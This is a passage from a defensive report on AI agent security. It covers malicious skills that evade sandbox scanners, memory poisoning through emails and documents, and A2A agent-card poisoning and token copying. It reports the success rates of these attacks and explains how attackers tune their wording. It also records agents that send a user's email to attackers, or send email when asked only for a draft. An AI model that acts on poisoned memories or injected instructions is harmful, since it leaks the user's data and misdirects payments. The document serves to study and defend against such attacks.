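4. It reports the skill if marked data goes to an address outside an approved list, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it runs a program from an untrusted source.

The tracking in step 2 reduces false positives, because many harmless skills read a password file or use the network. When Ji and colleagues removed the tracking, the false positive rate rose from 2% to 16%.

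On a synthetic benchmark of 150 malicious skills, each tested in its original form and in two disguised forms, SkillDetonate caught 97%. It caught 87% of the 622 real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench* that the researchers could run in a Linux sandbox, a figure that excludes the 81 they could not run. The synthetic test left out attacks that work by persuading a person, such as asking the user to paste a command into a terminal.

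Most misses on real skills happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so the sandbox had nothing to record. Another agent might have obeyed. Other misses involved skills that depended on a server that had gone offline or an account the researchers had not set up, and a few skills ran out of time. A skill can also check for signs that it is in a sandbox and hold back harmful actions until it is running elsewhere. *SkillSentry* (2026) addresses part of this problem by building the environment that a suspected behaviour needs. It then runs the same task with and without the skill. If a harmful effect appears only with the skill, the skill is probably the cause.

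Testing a skill with SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes, which is practical before installation. But like Liu and colleagues' runtime test, it would probably miss a skill that only biased the agent's advice.

### What a warning means

Even an accurate scanner can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because malicious skills are rare in most catalogues. Suppose a catalogue holds 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner with a 97% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate would give these results:

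| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| Harmless | 1,997 | 97,843 | 99,840 |
| Total | 2,152 | 97,848 | 100,000 |

Only 155 of the 2,152 flagged skills, or about 7%, are malicious. A flag on the Portuguese tax skill raises the chance that it is malicious from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 14. The owner of the shop-fitting firm should then wait to install it until someone has looked at what the scanner found, but she should not conclude that the publisher is a criminal. Without a warning, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. That is reassuring about an ordinary skill, but much less so if its author tested it against the same scanner.

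The 7% depends heavily on the false alarm rate and on how common malicious skills are. SkillDetonate's 2% false alarm rate comes from 3 false alarms in 150 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to almost 6%. Across that range, the share of warnings that are correct falls from about 27% to 3%. Malicious skills may also be rarer than 0.16%. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills behind that figure and found clear evidence of malicious intent in only 95. Counting only those would bring the 7% below 5%. On ClawHub at the height of ClawHavoc, when Koi judged 11.9% of skills malicious, about 87% of the same scanner's warnings would have been correct.

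Results from real catalogues differ just as widely. Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries, flagged 620, and confirmed by hand that 400 of those, nearly two-thirds, were malicious. The 5% false-positive rate from their benchmark would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but there were only 220. The benchmark's benign skills were popular ones, which may do more things that look risky. By contrast, Yang and colleagues obtained reports from NVIDIA's scanner for skills on ClawHub, and 45.8% of those skills had a recommendation against installation, which is so many that the warning gives the owner little help in choosing between skills.

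### Signatures and content hashes

Unlike a scan, a signature is used to verify who signed a package and whether it has changed since. The publisher's software computes a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file in the package changes, and signs it with a secret key that only the publisher should hold. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key and recomputes the hash from the files it received. If both checks succeed, the holder of that key signed the package and nobody has altered it since.

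Neither check establishes whether the skill is safe. A criminal can sign malware with his own key and produce a valid signature. Signatures would help against impersonation if a registry first confirmed which company held each key. The publisher who uploaded 85 skills under different brand names could have signed them all, but not with the brands' keys. Someone who stole a brand's key could still sign in its name.

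A content hash shows only whether two copies of a skill are the same, such as the copy a reviewer examined and the one an agent is about to use. It does not identify the publisher on its own. The reviewer's hash must come from somewhere an attacker cannot change, or the attacker could replace both the skill and the hash.

### Why a check at installation expires

A scan covers only the files the scanner received on the day it ran. If the publisher later releases a new version and the agent installs it automatically, the result no longer applies. The skill may also use web pages or servers that the scanner never checked.

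Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported a campaign on skills.sh in which clones of skills later became malicious. The campaign totaled 1.7 million installs, but the number of users may be lower because one person can install the same skill many times. A check made before the clones changed could have been correct at the time and still misled anyone who relied on it later.

The firm AIR demonstrated a related weakness in June 2026, when content that a skill linked to changed after the skill's review. By AIR's own count, 26,000 agents were involved. In an attack like this, the agent can read new content even though the skill's files are unchanged since the review.

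Pinning a skill to a hash guards against later changes to its files. The firm records the hash of the version it reviewed, and the agent won't load any other version until someone has checked it. Pinning would have kept a skills.sh clone as it was when reviewed, provided the malicious change was in the skill's own files. The hash has to cover the whole folder, since an attacker could change a script without touching SKILL.md. Ji and colleagues recommend checking the hash again before each run, which would also catch a skill that rewrites itself after installation. However, skills designed to update themselves stop working, and the firm has to review each legitimate fix before using it. Pinning also doesn't stop an attack that was already in the reviewed version.

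The hash also doesn't protect the firm when a skill fetches instructions from elsewhere. If the Portuguese tax skill includes an instruction to read the latest filing rules on the publisher's website, the hash covers the web address but not the page. As with the Moltbook skill, whoever controls the site can change the assistant's instructions without changing the hash. The firm could save the page in the skill folder and pin it with everything else, but the assistant would then miss later changes to the tax rules until someone reviewed a new copy.

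## How an agent's memory is poisoned, and what limits it

Pinning suits a skill because its files should stay the same until someone reviews a new version. An agent's memory has to change as the agent works, so a changed hash would not distinguish tampering from normal use. Some of those changes come from emails and documents that outsiders wrote. An attacker can therefore influence later sessions without getting anyone to install anything.

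### What agents store and what triggers it

Agents keep several kinds of memory, and a single product may combine them. Editable notes are short passages that the agent writes and later revises, such as the shop owner's wish to see any payment above £5,000. Extracted facts are brief statements that a language model pulls out of a session and stores in place of the full conversation, as in Mem0, an open-source memory system. Stored experiences are records of past tasks, with the steps and the outcome, which the agent can copy when a similar task comes up. The skills that Claude Code writes for itself are similar to stored experiences.

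Agents also differ in how they recall stored memories. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, loads its notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its notes only when the model calls a search tool. Other systems automatically look for entries close in meaning to the user's request.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which a write to memory can start:

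| What triggers the write | What determines the content | How an outsider can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself | The model mistakes text in a document for the user's instruction |
| A standing policy in the system prompt | The model's judgement of what is worth keeping | A document contains a plausible but false fact |
| The context fills up or the session ends | An automatic summary | Several passages repeat a false claim until it looks important |
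| The agent completes a task it may need to repeat | The agent's own account of the steps | A harmful step sits inside a procedure that otherwise works |

The user has to act only in the first case, and even there a stranger's text can substitute for the user's action. Automatic summaries may also run sooner than users expect. HERMES triggers one at 2,200 characters, about a page of text, so a single long document can be enough.

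### How an attack passes from one session to the next

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, describe memory with two formulas. They number an agent's sessions in order and give each session one task. When session $t$ ends, the system updates its memory:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is everything in memory after session $t$, and $M_{t-1}$ is what was there before it. The symbol $\tau_t$ stands for the full record of the session, including the user's request, every tool call, every result and the final answer. $U$ is whatever the memory system does to turn that record into stored entries, such as extracting facts or merging a new entry with an old one.

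Before session $t$ begins, the system looks up what it already has:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The retrieval method $\rho$ returns a set of entries $c_t$, which the harness puts into the context along with the user's new request $x_t$.

The attacker changes $M$ only indirectly. A hostile email reaches the agent as a tool result and becomes part of $\tau_t$, which $U$ processes together with the owner's words. Session $t$ reads from $M_{t-1}$, so the email's effect on memory first appears in the next session, after the email has left the context. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from, so all that remains may be one sentence with no sign that an outsider wrote it.

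### Why one stored entry gets many chances

An attack works only if the agent stores the hostile content, recalls it in a later session and then acts on it. Suppose an attacker emails the shop-fitting firm, claiming that the timber supplier's accounts department has a new address, which is really the attacker's. For illustration, assume the assistant has a 60% chance of storing the claim, a 50% chance of recalling it in any later session once it is stored, and a 40% chance of acting on it once recalled. The chance of harm in any one later session is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%.

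Over ten later sessions the risk is much higher. The assistant stores the claim only once, but every session brings another chance to recall it and act on it. If the claim is in memory, each session has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of causing harm and an 80% chance of passing safely. The chance of at least one harmful session is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx 0.54$$

or about 54%. More sessions can push this towards 60% but never past it, since in the other 40% of cases the assistant stored nothing. Halving the chance of storage would halve the ten-session risk to 27%. Halving the chance of acting would only reduce it to 39%, because the attacker gets so many attempts. For a long-lived agent, then, control over what enters memory is worth more than an equal improvement later on.

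The calculation assumes that, once the claim is in memory, sessions are independent and equally risky, but real sessions are not. When Yang and colleagues tested a memory system called Letta in MemoryDojo, the agent carried out the attack in 15.3% of later tasks but in only 16.7% of runs (each a series of sessions). If each later task had independently carried a 15.3% risk, the attack would have occurred in about 28% of even the shortest runs, which had only two later tasks. Instead, all the attacks occurred in a small number of runs, in which the agent obeyed the entry repeatedly. For a given average rate, the independence assumption therefore overstates how many users an attack reaches and understates how often it affects each user it reaches.

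### MINJA and its retest

Much of the current research starts from MINJA, an attack published in 2025. It targets an agent whose memory many users share, such as one that answers questions about patients for all of a hospital's staff. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks carefully worded questions until the agent stores misleading records, which it then uses to answer other people. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), MINJA's developers reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that the attack achieved its aim over 70% of the time on most datasets.

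Sunil and colleagues suspected that those rates depended on a nearly empty memory. They tested 50 versions of an attack meant to make a health-records agent answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When they added six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%. On GPT-4o-mini, the correct entries matched the new question more closely and displaced the false ones from the results. When the researchers let the agent recall ten entries at a time instead of three, the success rates rose again to 38% and 27%.

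The retest used one pair of patients, one question and two small models that were already old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. But it does show that an attack's success depends on what else is in memory and how much of that memory the agent reads.

### Attacks through documents and email

Most later studies assume an attacker with less access, who cannot talk to the agent but can send or publish something it will read.

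Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested memory poisoning through emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant. They combined five memory systems with four models and ran 16 scenarios five times each. The assistants stored about 98% of the attacks and acted on them at an average rate of about 60%. The high storage rate is unsurprising, since these systems tend to keep every interaction. The 60% rate comes from tests using a request that suited the attack, such as asking the assistant to email the colleague whose address the attacker had falsified.

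In other products the model decides what to save. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. They built a reusable attack by having one model propose wordings and another criticise the failures, and tested it on 700 combinations of document and false memory. GPT-5.5 stored false memories about how the assistant should talk or what the user liked 99.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64.2% of the time. For false memories about actions with tools, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Sonnet. An earlier, simpler attack that posed as a user review succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.5, so the automated search for better wording accounted for much of the danger.

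The topic of the later request made an even bigger difference. A separate model selected memories for the assistant, and it retrieved the false one at least 90% of the time for related requests, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated ones. When the request was related, the attack succeeded across all three stages in 41% to 74% of conversation tests, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of tests of agent actions. When the request was unrelated, the success rate never exceeded 5%. A false note about the timber supplier would therefore be most dangerous when the firm deals with that supplier, which is also when the attacker wants it to work.

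Systems that summarise or rewrite sessions before storing them can accidentally disrupt an attack. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive this process. It combines the harmful claim and a trigger phrase in a single statement, so that the system is less likely to discard one of them, and makes the trigger resemble a name, because rewriting tends to leave names unchanged. The paper's highest reported success rate is 95%. The attack takes more than a single email, because the attacker must either share a memory with the victim, for example in a team's chat channel, or plant a document that the victim's agent will process. The trigger must then appear again in a later request or document. The result is mainly a warning against relying on summarisation as a defence.

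### When an agent stores an instruction but does not act on it

A stored instruction may have no visible effect for a long time. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested this in October on 29 hosted versions of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attacker had placed two false documents in a company's document store. Together, they instructed the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked the agent to draft a project update.

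Seven of the 29 models sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another 11 did so in some runs. The user had asked only for a draft, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never sent any email. They sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, even though they had often stored the instruction. When Leong gave them the text of a message and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku in 6.

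GPT-5.4 would have appeared harmless in a test that used only the first request. Storing a poisoned instruction is therefore a failure whatever the agent does next, because nobody can foresee every request the user will make. The firm might also switch its assistant to another model and keep the old memory. Leong suggests that an instruction one model ignored could then affect its successor, though the experiments did not show this.

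### How much the memory system matters

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B, on a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. OpenClaw stored 34% of the attacks on average and HERMES 67%. Of the stored attacks, 17% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. The overall success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results, was roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

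Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its notes into every session without a search. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, of which OpenClaw stored 8% and HERMES 65%. In many tests, though, the agent received the hostile text in a block marked as untrusted, so the rates might differ if it fetched the text itself.

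Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems in MemoryDojo. They added one hostile passage to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or team chat. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna in 93 runs of related tasks. For the last column, another model tuned the attack using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs.

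| Memory system | Stored | Recalled in later tasks | Acted on when recalled | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Runs affected, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
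| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the systems stored nearly every attack, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti keeps the original text but returns only short statements about how things relate, and in at least one banking run those statements left out the attack. Mem0 stored fewer attacks, probably because it dropped or altered some when extracting facts. Tuning raised Mem0's storage rate to 77%, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a prepared attacker can get through such a filter.

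Tuning also changed when the harm occurred. With the ordinary attack, the agent was more likely to obey in the session where it first read the passage than in any given later task. With the tuned attack, it was more likely to obey in a later task in all five systems. In A-MEM, for example, it obeyed immediately in 19% of runs but in 44% of later tasks. A firm that checked the assistant only on the day the email arrived would miss most of the damage.

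An established memory gave some protection, as in the MINJA retest. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before runs that mixed all four kinds of work, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. It fell to zero for Letta, which had been among the most exposed to the tuned attack. The attack still affected at least one later task in 45% of Memora's runs, because each run offered many opportunities.

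Published rates differ so much partly because the studies count different events. Dash and colleagues call an attack successful once the hostile content is in memory, while Leong counts only emails sent to the attacker. The rates also depend on what the user asks the agent to do. Leong's user asked the agent to save the rules it found, which helps to explain why all nine open models in a companion experiment stored the false rule. Torres and colleagues chose a later request to suit each attack, but MemoryDojo's later tasks were ordinary work, so its rates of harm are lower. The MemoryDojo figures are probably the better guide to an attacker who sends one email and hopes it works, while the higher figures are more relevant to one who knows the firm and its suppliers.

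### Evidence from products

Most of these experiments used research software or a reconstruction of a product. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public web interfaces of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.6 stored it in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in their other tests, so these rates don't apply to attacks in general, but they do confirm that the products' own safeguards did not stop the writes.

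Dash and colleagues also list incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building agents. The Bedrock case was a demonstration by security researchers at Unit 42, who showed in October 2025 that a malicious web page could corrupt an agent's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a commercial use of the technique in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. They called it AI Recommendation Poisoning because it aims to plant a lasting recommendation in an assistant's memory.

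A recommendation of this kind is hard for the user to notice. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a marketing page that makes an assistant remember a preference for one brand of drink. The assistant's shopping advice is no longer impartial, but nothing goes missing and no strange email goes out. If a timber merchant did this to the shop-fitting firm, the owner might see only a sensible-looking list of suppliers, always with the same name at the top.

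### Filtering what the agent stores

A filter can stop hostile text before the agent reads it or before the system writes it to memory. Detectors built for prompt injection work at the first point, and they catch some kinds of attack much more often than others. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68% of memory attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained commands, triggers or conspicuous repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for injections, it flagged 85% of attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as polite requests or plain statements.

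Larger models may do better. In Leong's experiments, three frontier models recognised the false compliance document that smaller classifiers had let through. But a message can give a false new address for a supplier without containing anything a reader could identify as suspicious.

Another option is to tell the assistant not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several versions of this instruction, including one they improved through automated search. On Kimi K2.6, the improved instruction cut the storage rate from 95% to 6.2%, but an attacker who knew about the defence raised it to 64.6%. A simpler instruction combined with markers around outside text kept Kimi's rate to 3.0% against such an attacker, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was still 56.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored almost nothing under either defence. A firm would therefore have to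 test the instruction on the model it uses and retest it after an upgrade.

The researchers checked that assistants with the improved instruction still saved things when a user directly asked them to, but the instruction could also prevent other useful notes. The invoice assistant's note that the timber supplier bills monthly came from the supplier's invoices, so an assistant that strictly obeyed the instruction would never have written it.

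Memory filters can weigh the source of each entry as well as its wording before saving it. Torres and colleagues built one, AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each proposed entry from 0 to 1 on several scales, and the system then applies fixed formulas to the scores. One formula multiplies a score for the type of entry by one minus a score for its origin, and the system rejects the entry if the result is 0.6 or more. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so the system rejects an instruction from that email because the result is 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. The same instruction from the user gets a result of 0 and passes.

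However, contact details have a type score of 0.1, so they cannot reach 0.6 from any source. The other formula measures usefulness, and an essential address passes it even with no trust. The middle level would therefore accept the false address for the timber supplier's accounts department. This may help explain why it still let through at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

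At the strictest level, one model explicitly checks whether an entry could redirect messages or otherwise change the agent's behaviour, and rejects the entry if the risk looks high. A second model then checks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first. This level admitted an average of 15% of the attacks with three of the four models tested, but 77% with the small Llama model, which applied the checklist poorly.

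AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the agent recalls them. With that screen and the strictest level combined, total attack success fell below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama. The assistant lost little usefulness. On one memory system, the similarity of its answers to the reference answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models, and it chose the correct tool about as often as before.

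These results are encouraging, but they don't yet show how well the system would work in a real office. The usefulness test covered five simulated working days, the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and their attacker did not know about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues' results on Kimi show how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter. The system also needs extra model calls for each entry it considers, and a malicious skill that edited the memory files directly would bypass the write filter.

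Sunil and colleagues found that a memory filter can easily be too strict or too lenient. Their system gave each proposed entry a trust score and stored only those that scored high. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 proposed entries, which kept out malicious ones but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were malicious. The judge was scoring entries on how convincing they looked, which the attacker controlled.

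### Keeping recalled text from taking control

Some hostile entries will get past any filter, so the system also has to limit what they can do. This is easier if it records each entry's provenance, meaning where the entry came from and what has changed it since. If the note about the supplier's new address still carried the label "outside email, not verified", the harness could let the assistant mention the address to the owner but not send anything to it. Dash and colleagues recommend recording provenance and adding rules that demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources. But a label doesn't show whether the source was honest. If a criminal took over the timber supplier's mailbox, the criminal's messages would carry the supplier's label.

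Summaries make it harder to record where a memory came from because they mix sources. An entry that combines the owner's request with a sentence from a stranger's email would still need a label showing that it contains a stranger's text, or summarising would remove the warning.

The system can also treat memories as information, not instructions. AM-Sentry's recall screen does this for entries from untrusted sources. The way a memory system presents its entries may help too. In Torres and colleagues' tests, ExpeL, which stores past experiences, had the lowest rates of acting on poisoned memories, between 28% and 63%. They attribute this to ExpeL presenting memories as earlier examples rather than established facts. But ExpeL was by far the most vulnerable of the five systems to ordinary prompt injection, at 92%, so its design is not safer overall. Separating facts from instructions also doesn't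 protect against false facts. If the assistant believes a false new address for the supplier, it will use that address when the owner asks it to email the supplier.

A stricter approach limits which tools and details recalled text can affect. Leong compared six defences on nine open models, with 40 runs for each combination. Filters that checked the user's request failed because the attack arrived in a retrieved document. Small classifiers that checked the retrieved documents missed it, and security rules in the system prompt did not protect any model whose results Leong could reproduce. Only removing the tool that reads stored entries worked, cutting the attack's success rate to zero on eight of the nine models.

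The agents still completed their ordinary task every time without that tool. But the task was to draft an email in a fresh run with nothing stored beforehand, so the test could not detect the loss of a useful memory. Removing recall also did not stop every attack. In a separate test, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI went back to the document store, found the original false rule and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. An attack can survive outside memory, so a firm that finds a poisoned entry also has to find and remove the document that produced it.

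Leong also tried a narrower restriction, which lets the agent recall memories but removes unauthorised addresses and forwarding rules from them. Leong describes the results, from three models, as a proof of concept. The same idea would suit the invoice assistant, which could use its notes to decide how to lay out a payment summary or when to expect a bill, while the harness took every email address and bank account from the firm's supplier records. The drawback is that someone must keep those records correct without relying on the assistant's memory.

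### Expiry and rollback

Giving entries an expiry date limits the number of sessions in which a poisoned one can cause harm. In the earlier example, deleting the false claim after three sessions would reduce the risk of harm from 54% to about 29%. In four of the systems in MemoryDojo, the attack's effect already declined naturally in later sessions. Letta showed no such decline and still carried out the attack in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the original email, probably because part of its memory stays in the context permanently. Expiry should help such a system most, but the owner's £5,000 rule would expire as well unless the system exempted entries that came from her.

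Sunil and colleagues proposed a gentler version in which an entry's trust score falls with age. Their experiments did not show that it works. One of the two memories was empty, and in the other all 54 malicious entries had perfect trust scores, so a simulated check at the usual threshold removed none of them.

Rollback means restoring memory to an earlier state after someone discovers an attack. The firm would need dated copies of the memory and a record of when the hostile content entered. Restoring a copy from before that date would remove the false address, but it would also erase everything legitimate the assistant had learned since, which could be a great deal if the attack went undiscovered for three months.

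Deleting only the bad entry loses less, but it may leave copies behind. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the system records that session too, and the new record can contain the attack. Yang and colleagues traced this in MemoryDojo. With the tuned attack on A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that recalled hostile content recalled at least one of these later entries, and 13% recalled only later entries, so deleting the original would not have protected them. To clean the memory properly, the system would have to record which entries influenced each session, so that someone could trace the false address through everything the assistant wrote after reading it.

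## What is handed over when an agent delegates to a remote agent

The shop-fitting firm cannot look for and delete copies of documents its assistant has sent to another company's agent, such as the customs broker's agent in the dispute over the Portuguese tiles. It can at least do this when it finds a false note in its assistant's memory.

### One delegation from start to finish

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the customs dispute would go roughly like this:

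1. The assistant reads the broker's agent card, a small file in a standard format. The card gives the agent's name and owner, the address for requests, the login methods it accepts and short descriptions of the jobs it can do. The assistant can fetch the card from a fixed location on the broker's website or find it in a catalogue, or the firm can supply it in advance.
2. The assistant obtains a login credential. A2A leaves this step to other systems, so the firm might register with the broker's login service. The assistant then attaches the credential to every request, and the broker's server has to check it each time.
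3. The assistant sends a message asking the agent to dispute the charge, with the invoice attached. The broker's agent could answer a simple question immediately, but here it opens a task, assigns it an ID and starts work.
4. The two agents exchange more messages. If the broker's agent needs the packing list, it changes the task's status to "input required" and asks for it. If it needs permission to write to the port, it changes the status to "authorization required" and explains what it wants to do.
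5. The broker's agent marks the task as completed and returns an artifact, which is A2A's name for whatever a task produces. Here that might be the port's decision and copies of the letters. The harness adds the artifact to the assistant's context, and the assistant goes back to the invoice.

A2A calls the job descriptions on a card "skills", but they are only descriptions and have nothing to do with installable skills.

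The assistant can follow the task's status but can't see how the broker's agent works. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller learns nothing about its model, tools, memory or plans. This lets companies cooperate without exposing their systems to each other, but it also means the broker's agent could pass the Portuguese documents to a translation company's agent without the firm knowing.

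### Remote agents and local subagents

Many agents split a long job among subagents that the same operator runs. If the firm used its own second agent to read long contracts, it would choose that agent's model, write its instructions, limit its access and keep its logs. The firm could not do any of this with the broker's agent.

A local subagent can still be dangerous, because it may read a hostile document and pass on what it read. Agents on the same machine can also interfere with each other without delegating anything. The identity software company Okta describes a September 2025 finding by the researcher Johann Rehberger. An attacker who hijacked GitHub's Copilot through prompt injection could have it rewrite one of Claude's settings files in the same project. The next time someone used Claude, it would run the attacker's code and could then reconfigure Copilot.

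After an attack, an operator that has delegated to a remote agent depends on what the company running that agent is willing to disclose, whereas with a local subagent it can inspect the whole system and repair it.

### What A2A settles and what it leaves open

A2A standardizes how agents make requests of each other, but leaves most questions about permission to the companies that run the agents. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* identifies what the standard specifies and what it leaves to those companies. AGNTCY is an open project that develops identity tools for agents, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but it supports its claims with the standard's own text.

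| Matter | What A2A 1.0 provides | What each company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an agent | A card format and a fixed location for the card | Which catalogues and companies to trust |
| Checking the card | An optional signature, with exact rules for verifying it | Whether to insist on a signature, and whose to accept |
| Access to a task | A required authorization check on every operation, such as reading or cancelling a task | The rules that the check applies |
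| Requests for more authority | A status that pauses the task and can pass the request up the chain | What an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |
| Naming the action | A free-form message | How to identify the requested action and check that the caller may request it |

The check on task operations stops the broker's other clients from reading the firm's dispute just by guessing its ID. But it doesn't determine what the broker's agent may do while working on the dispute.

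If the broker's agent pauses to ask whether it can write to the port and the firm's owner approves, A2A doesn't define whether she has approved one letter or every letter about that shipment. According to AGNTCY, under the current draft of the standard, the "authorization required" status grants no permission by itself, and an approval doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. Each company still has to write the rest of its approval policy.

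Free-form messages are also hard to check against security rules. A request to a conventional program names the operation, such as "delete file", so a rule can allow or block it. An A2A request might contain only a sentence asking the agent to sort out a customs charge. The receiving agent has to infer which operation the caller wants, so a rule has no named operation to check when the message arrives. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller also declares the operation. The declaration could narrow what the caller was already allowed to request but never widen it, since otherwise a caller could gain authority by claiming it.

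### Data leaves the firm's control

The assistant's model writes the message to the broker's agent and chooses the attachments. For a customs dispute, the broker's agent needs only the tile invoice and the shipping papers. The model might also attach the supplier's other invoices for completeness, and these would reveal the firm's prices and volumes.

The broker's agent can also ask for more information. Unit 42 warn that a malicious agent can adapt its strategy and build false trust over many exchanges, whereas a hostile document gets only one attempt. By asking a series of reasonable questions about a shipment, such an agent could learn a lot about the firm's suppliers and finances, even if the assistant would have refused to send all that information at once.

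The firm can't use A2A to get the documents back. The assistant can ask the broker's agent to cancel the task, but the standard doesn't guarantee that this will succeed, and cancelling doesn't delete files the broker has already received. How long the broker keeps them depends on its contract with the firm and on the law.

The assistant might also send the documents to the wrong agent. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* points out that an agent choosing a helper from several cards can judge them only by their text, so a rogue agent can win tasks by exaggerating its abilities. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* reports an attack in which instructions hidden in a card can cause the calling agent to send a user's data to the attacker. The conference talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* describes a similar weakness in systems that copy an outside agent's card into the calling agent's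 own instructions. A skill's description creates the same risk when the harness puts it in the system prompt.

An attacker can also copy the broker's card and change only the address for requests. Ghumare calls this shadowing, after a write-up by Palo Alto Networks, and recommends that callers verify the signature on each card. That works if the assistant knows which key belongs to the broker. But the signature can include a web address for fetching the key, and an attacker could sign a fake card with his own key and give his own address. The signature would then be valid, so the assistant also has to check that the key's address belongs to the broker.

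As with a signed skill, a genuine signature doesn't prove that the broker is honest or competent. For a small firm, the simplest precaution is probably to give the assistant the addresses of a few approved companies and not let it search for others.

### Authority passes down the chain

Suppose the broker's agent has to write to the port from the firm's email account. The assistant already has an access token for that account, so the easiest thing is to send the agent a copy. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The mail server couldn't distinguish the assistant from the broker's agent, or from a thief who had found the token in the broker's logs.

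The safer rule is that authority should narrow, or at least never grow, as a task moves along a chain of agents. If $P_0$ is the set of things the assistant may do for the firm, $P_1$ is the set for the broker's agent and $P_2$ is the set for the translation company's agent, the rule is

$$P_2 \subseteq P_1 \subseteq P_0$$

where $\subseteq$ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The table compares a chain that narrows authority with one in which each agent passes on the same token.

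| Agent | Narrowed authority | Copied token |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant | Read all the firm's email and send from its account | Read all the firm's email and send from its account |
| Broker's agent | Read emails about one shipment and write to the port about it | Read all the firm's email and send from its account |
| Translation company's agent | Read one email about that shipment | Read all the firm's email and send from its account |

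Copying the token satisfies the formula only because all three sets are equal. The copy grants the same authority as the original, so the translation company's agent could read the owner's private correspondence and reset passwords through her inbox.

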